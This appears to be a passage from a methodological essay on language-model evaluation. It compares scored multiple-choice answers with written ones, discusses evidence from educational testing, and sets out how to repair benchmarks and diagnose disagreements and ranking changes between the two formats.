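Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, provide the best evidence that the methods measure different things. They tested 21 open-weight models, with up to 405 billion parameters, on 1,048 pairs of sentences. For each pair, they compared the sentences' probabilities and also asked the model about their grammar. Both methods were fairly accurate, but they agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25.

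If each method were right on 90% of the pairs, a kappa of 0.25 would mean that they agreed on 86.5% of the pairs but shared only about a third of their errors. Two methods that drew on the same knowledge with little noise would share far more of them.

Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers about grammar reflect special access to its own probabilities, and found no sign that they do. A model's answers predicted its own sentence probabilities no better than those of a nearly identical model trained from different random starting values. Models below 70 billion parameters did better with sentence probabilities, and larger ones did better with prompts. The idea that prompting merely hides knowledge does not explain the larger models' results. Song and colleagues conclude that prompted knowledge is "real, but distinct" from the knowledge behind the probabilities. The divergence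 that Bondielli and colleagues found between ranking statements and answering prompts also supports this conclusion.

On this view, sentence probabilities are suitable for studying what a base or small model has learned, and written answers for predicting how a chat model will behave. Forced choices are suitable for testing systems that choose among given options. Balepur and colleagues give two examples of such use, judging other models' answers and re-ranking search results. The test's format still has to match the system's, because a system that ranks full texts by probability needs a different test from one that writes the letter of its choice.

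An evaluator could use this view to excuse almost any faulty test. If a missing space in the prompt makes the scores meaningless, the evaluator has not discovered a second ability. *Trait Equivalence as Construct Validity of Score Interpretation* (Messick, 1991) sets a stricter standard for deciding whether different test formats measure the same thing. It requires both convergent evidence and discriminant evidence, which shows that measures of one ability differ from measures of others.

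Suppose letter scores in history, across 50 models, correlate at 0.9 with letter scores in chemistry but at only 0.5 with written-answer scores in history. The letter scores then probably reflect skill with the letter format more than knowledge of history, so it would be wrong to call them a separate measure of historical knowledge.

### Evidence from educational testing

*Effects of response format on achievement and aptitude assessment results* (Breuer, Scherndl and Ortner, 2023) combined 102 studies comparing multiple-choice tests with written ones. Scores in the two formats had an average correlation of 0.67, and students scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher on multiple choice. The correlation was 0.80 when the written answers were short and 0.46 when they were essays. The score differences showed signs of publication bias, so the true average difference may be slightly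 larger or smaller.

A correlation of 0.67 does not prove that the formats measure different abilities, because errors in either test lower it. The standard correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation/√(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Correcting for reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.70 raises an observed correlation of 0.67 to 0.87. Written tests are often the less reliable of the two formats. *Should essays and other "open-ended"-type questions retain a place* (Hift, 2014) describes a final medical examination in which different examiners gave significantly different marks on half of the written questions.

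Hift also reports an earlier meta-analysis by Michael Rodriguez, in which the two formats correlated at 0.92 when they used the same question text and at 0.85 when they did not. Rodriguez's uncorrected average was 0.67, the same as in the newer analysis, so the higher figures are presumably corrected for measurement error.

The correlation also varies by subject. In one set of school tests that Hift reviews, it was 0.94 in algebra and biology, 0.83 in US government and 0.74 in English. This fits the early findings of *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests* (1977), which tested 199 students on mathematical reasoning and verbal comprehension. *Stop Worrying about Multiple-Choice* concludes that the format makes no difference when testing knowledge of facts.

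What a question asks can matter more than whether it is multiple-choice or written. Hift cites correlations close to 1 between the two formats when both ask about the same detailed case, but low correlations between questions on different content in the same format. A multiple-choice question about treating a particular patient can require more reasoning than a written question that asks for a list of symptoms. In one medical exam, over half of the multiple-choice questions tested higher-level thinking, compared with a quarter of the written ones.

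Some studies also check both formats against an outside standard. Schult and Sparfeldt (2016) used school grades to assess two international tests, PIRLS for reading and TIMSS for mathematics. Scores in each format correlated with grades at about 0.5, and the correlations differed between formats by only 0.01 to 0.02.

These findings support using multiple choice to compare students, but they apply only partly to language models. A student taking a multiple-choice test still chooses an answer, whereas candidate scoring reads probabilities from a model that may have been about to write something else. The educational evidence is therefore relevant to deciding whether to show the options, but is little help in predicting whether scored and written answers will match. Students' total scores can also be highly correlated even when many results on individual questions differ.

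### The case for repairing multiple choice

Balepur and colleagues argue for improving multiple-choice tests instead of abandoning them. Comparisons based on people's preferences are closer to real use, but they are hard to extend to every subject, hard to reproduce and easy to manipulate. To test generation, they recommend either removing the options and asking for a short answer, or keeping the options and also grading the model's explanation for its choice. An explanation can reveal a lucky guess or earn partial credit for a reasonable wrong choice.

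They also propose fixes for the questions and the marking. Question writers can use educators' checklists for finding ambiguous wording and options that are accidentally correct. To discourage guessing, evaluators can subtract points for wrong answers and let the model abstain. With *k* options, a penalty of 1/(*k* − 1) makes the expected gain from a random guess zero. Candidate scoring never abstains, so the evaluator would have to add a rule, such as treating a very low option mass as an abstention.

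Contrast sets can show whether a model uses the question at all. In one pair from the paper, both questions have the options "the sun" and "rain". The first asks what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, and the second asks what increases moisture. A model that chooses from the options alone will give the same answer to both and get one wrong.

Item response theory, another method from education, estimates the ability of each model and the properties of each question together. A common version is

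P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp[−*a*(θ − *b*)])

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how well the question separates strong models from weak ones. A question that only the best model gets right has the same success rate as one that only the worst model gets right, but the second would tend to have a negative *a*. A negative *a* suggests a mistake in the question or its answer key.

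These repairs make a forced-choice score better evidence of what a model knows. None of them ensures that the model would write the top-scored option, so a repaired benchmark still needs a free-generation check.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

When the two answers differ, the evaluator can run the affected questions in all four combinations of options shown or hidden and answer scored or generated. Both scored runs should use content scoring, since label scoring needs listed options. Suppose accuracy is as follows:

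| | Scored | Written |
|---|---|---|
| **Options shown** | 80% | 78% |
| **Options hidden** | 62% | 50% |

The 80% and the 50% differ by 30 points. Switching from scoring to writing lowers the result by 2 points when the options are visible and by 12 when they are hidden. Hiding the options lowers it by 18 points under scoring and by 28 under writing. Because the size of each effect depends on the other, there is no single correct way to divide the 30 points between them.

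The evaluator should first read the answer to a question to rule out a grading error. The pattern of answers to that question then suggests which comparison to make next.

| Observed pattern | Likely causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | It avoids the topic, or it objects to choosing from this list | Hide the options and let it write. A refusal again points to the topic, and an answer points to the list |
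| It writes an answer outside the list | The list omits its usual answer, or the prompt has confused it | Hide the options and let it write. The same answer points to a gap in the list, and an answer that fits an option points to the prompt |
| It writes a different option from the top-scored one | The scores reflect a letter preference, or writing changes the choice | Show the options in a new order and repeat both runs. A scored choice that stays on the same letter points to a letter preference, and one that follows its text points to writing |
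| It recognises the answer when scored with options shown, but does not write it with options hidden | The list supplies the answer, or the model has trouble writing it | Show the options and let it write. A correct answer points to help from the list, and a wrong one points to writing |
| It writes the correct answer but scores another one higher | Reasoning finds the answer, or the scoring rule is at fault | Keep the options as they were and have it write only the answer. A wrong answer points to reasoning, and a correct one points to the scoring rule |

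A test on one question proves little, especially if the model samples its answers. The evaluator should run the test on all the questions that show the pattern and count the results. Some patterns may have more than one cause.

### Why agreement does not prove validity

Sometimes the two answers agree because the two methods measure nearly the same thing, for example when a model always starts its reply with an option letter. Perfect agreement then confirms that the scoring works, but it adds no evidence that the question tests what the evaluator intended.

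The two methods can also share an error. If the model saw the test questions in training, it may both write the memorised answer and give it the highest score. Balepur and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 had seen 45% of the test set of RACE, a reading benchmark. Hu and Frank had no strong reason to expect such contamination to help one method more than another, which reassured them because they were studying the difference between methods. But if it helps both, a free-generation check may not detect it. New questions, written after the model's training cutoff, would be a better test.

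Badly written questions cause a similar problem. One commonsense question asks how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and succeeding. The options are "relieved", "accomplished" and "proud". The official answer is "accomplished", but the people who rated the options found another one more plausible. Balepur and colleagues report that this happened with more than 20% of the commonsense questions in one study. If a model always gave "proud" the highest score and also wrote it when answering freely, the benchmark would count both answers as wrong. A model that did the same with "accomplished" would be equally consistent, but its correct marks would be weak evidence of common sense.

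Agreement is therefore evidence only of convergent validity. To learn whether a test predicts anything useful, an evaluator needs an outside standard, such as the school grades Schult and Sparfeldt used. For a chat model, that standard could be how often it correctly answers real users' questions on the same subject.

### When rankings survive a gap

Many people use benchmarks only to compare models, so a large gap between scored and written accuracy may not matter to them. If the gap is the same for every model, the ranking stays the same. An uneven gap can change it, even if the average gap is no larger:

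| Model | Scored | Written, with a gap of 10 points | Written, with gaps of 14, 6 and 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | **82%** | **72%** | 68% |
| Q | 79% | 69% | **73%** |
| R | 70% | 60% | 60% |

P leads Q by 3 points when scored, so the order reverses if P's gap is more than 3 points larger than Q's. Here it is 8 points larger. A ranking can stay the same even if the gap varies somewhat between models. For example, random guessing narrows the differences between models but never puts a weaker one ahead on average.

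Studies of students confirm that the size of the average score gap between formats is a poor guide to its effect on rankings. In the 39 cases where Breuer and colleagues had both figures, the correlation between the average score difference and the agreement between formats was −0.03. The size of the average gap is therefore no reason to trust or reject a ranking.

The gap between forced-choice and free-generation scores probably differs between language models. Hu and Frank found larger gaps in smaller and less-trained base models, so forced choice can make these models look closer to stronger ones than their written answers would. For Mistral, the order reverses, with the base version beating the tuned version by 9 points on sentence probabilities but losing by 21 points when prompted. Rankings also changed when Chandak and colleagues replaced multiple choice with answer matching.

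A check on one model therefore cannot validate a leaderboard. The evaluator needs to give the same sample of questions to each model whose order matters and compare their gaps. Comparing gaps takes a larger sample than measuring one. In the paired example with 100 items, the gap had a standard error of 4.8 points. If two models each had that error independently, the difference between their gaps would have a standard error of nearly 7 points, which is too large to reliably detect the 8-point difference that reversed the order of P and Q.
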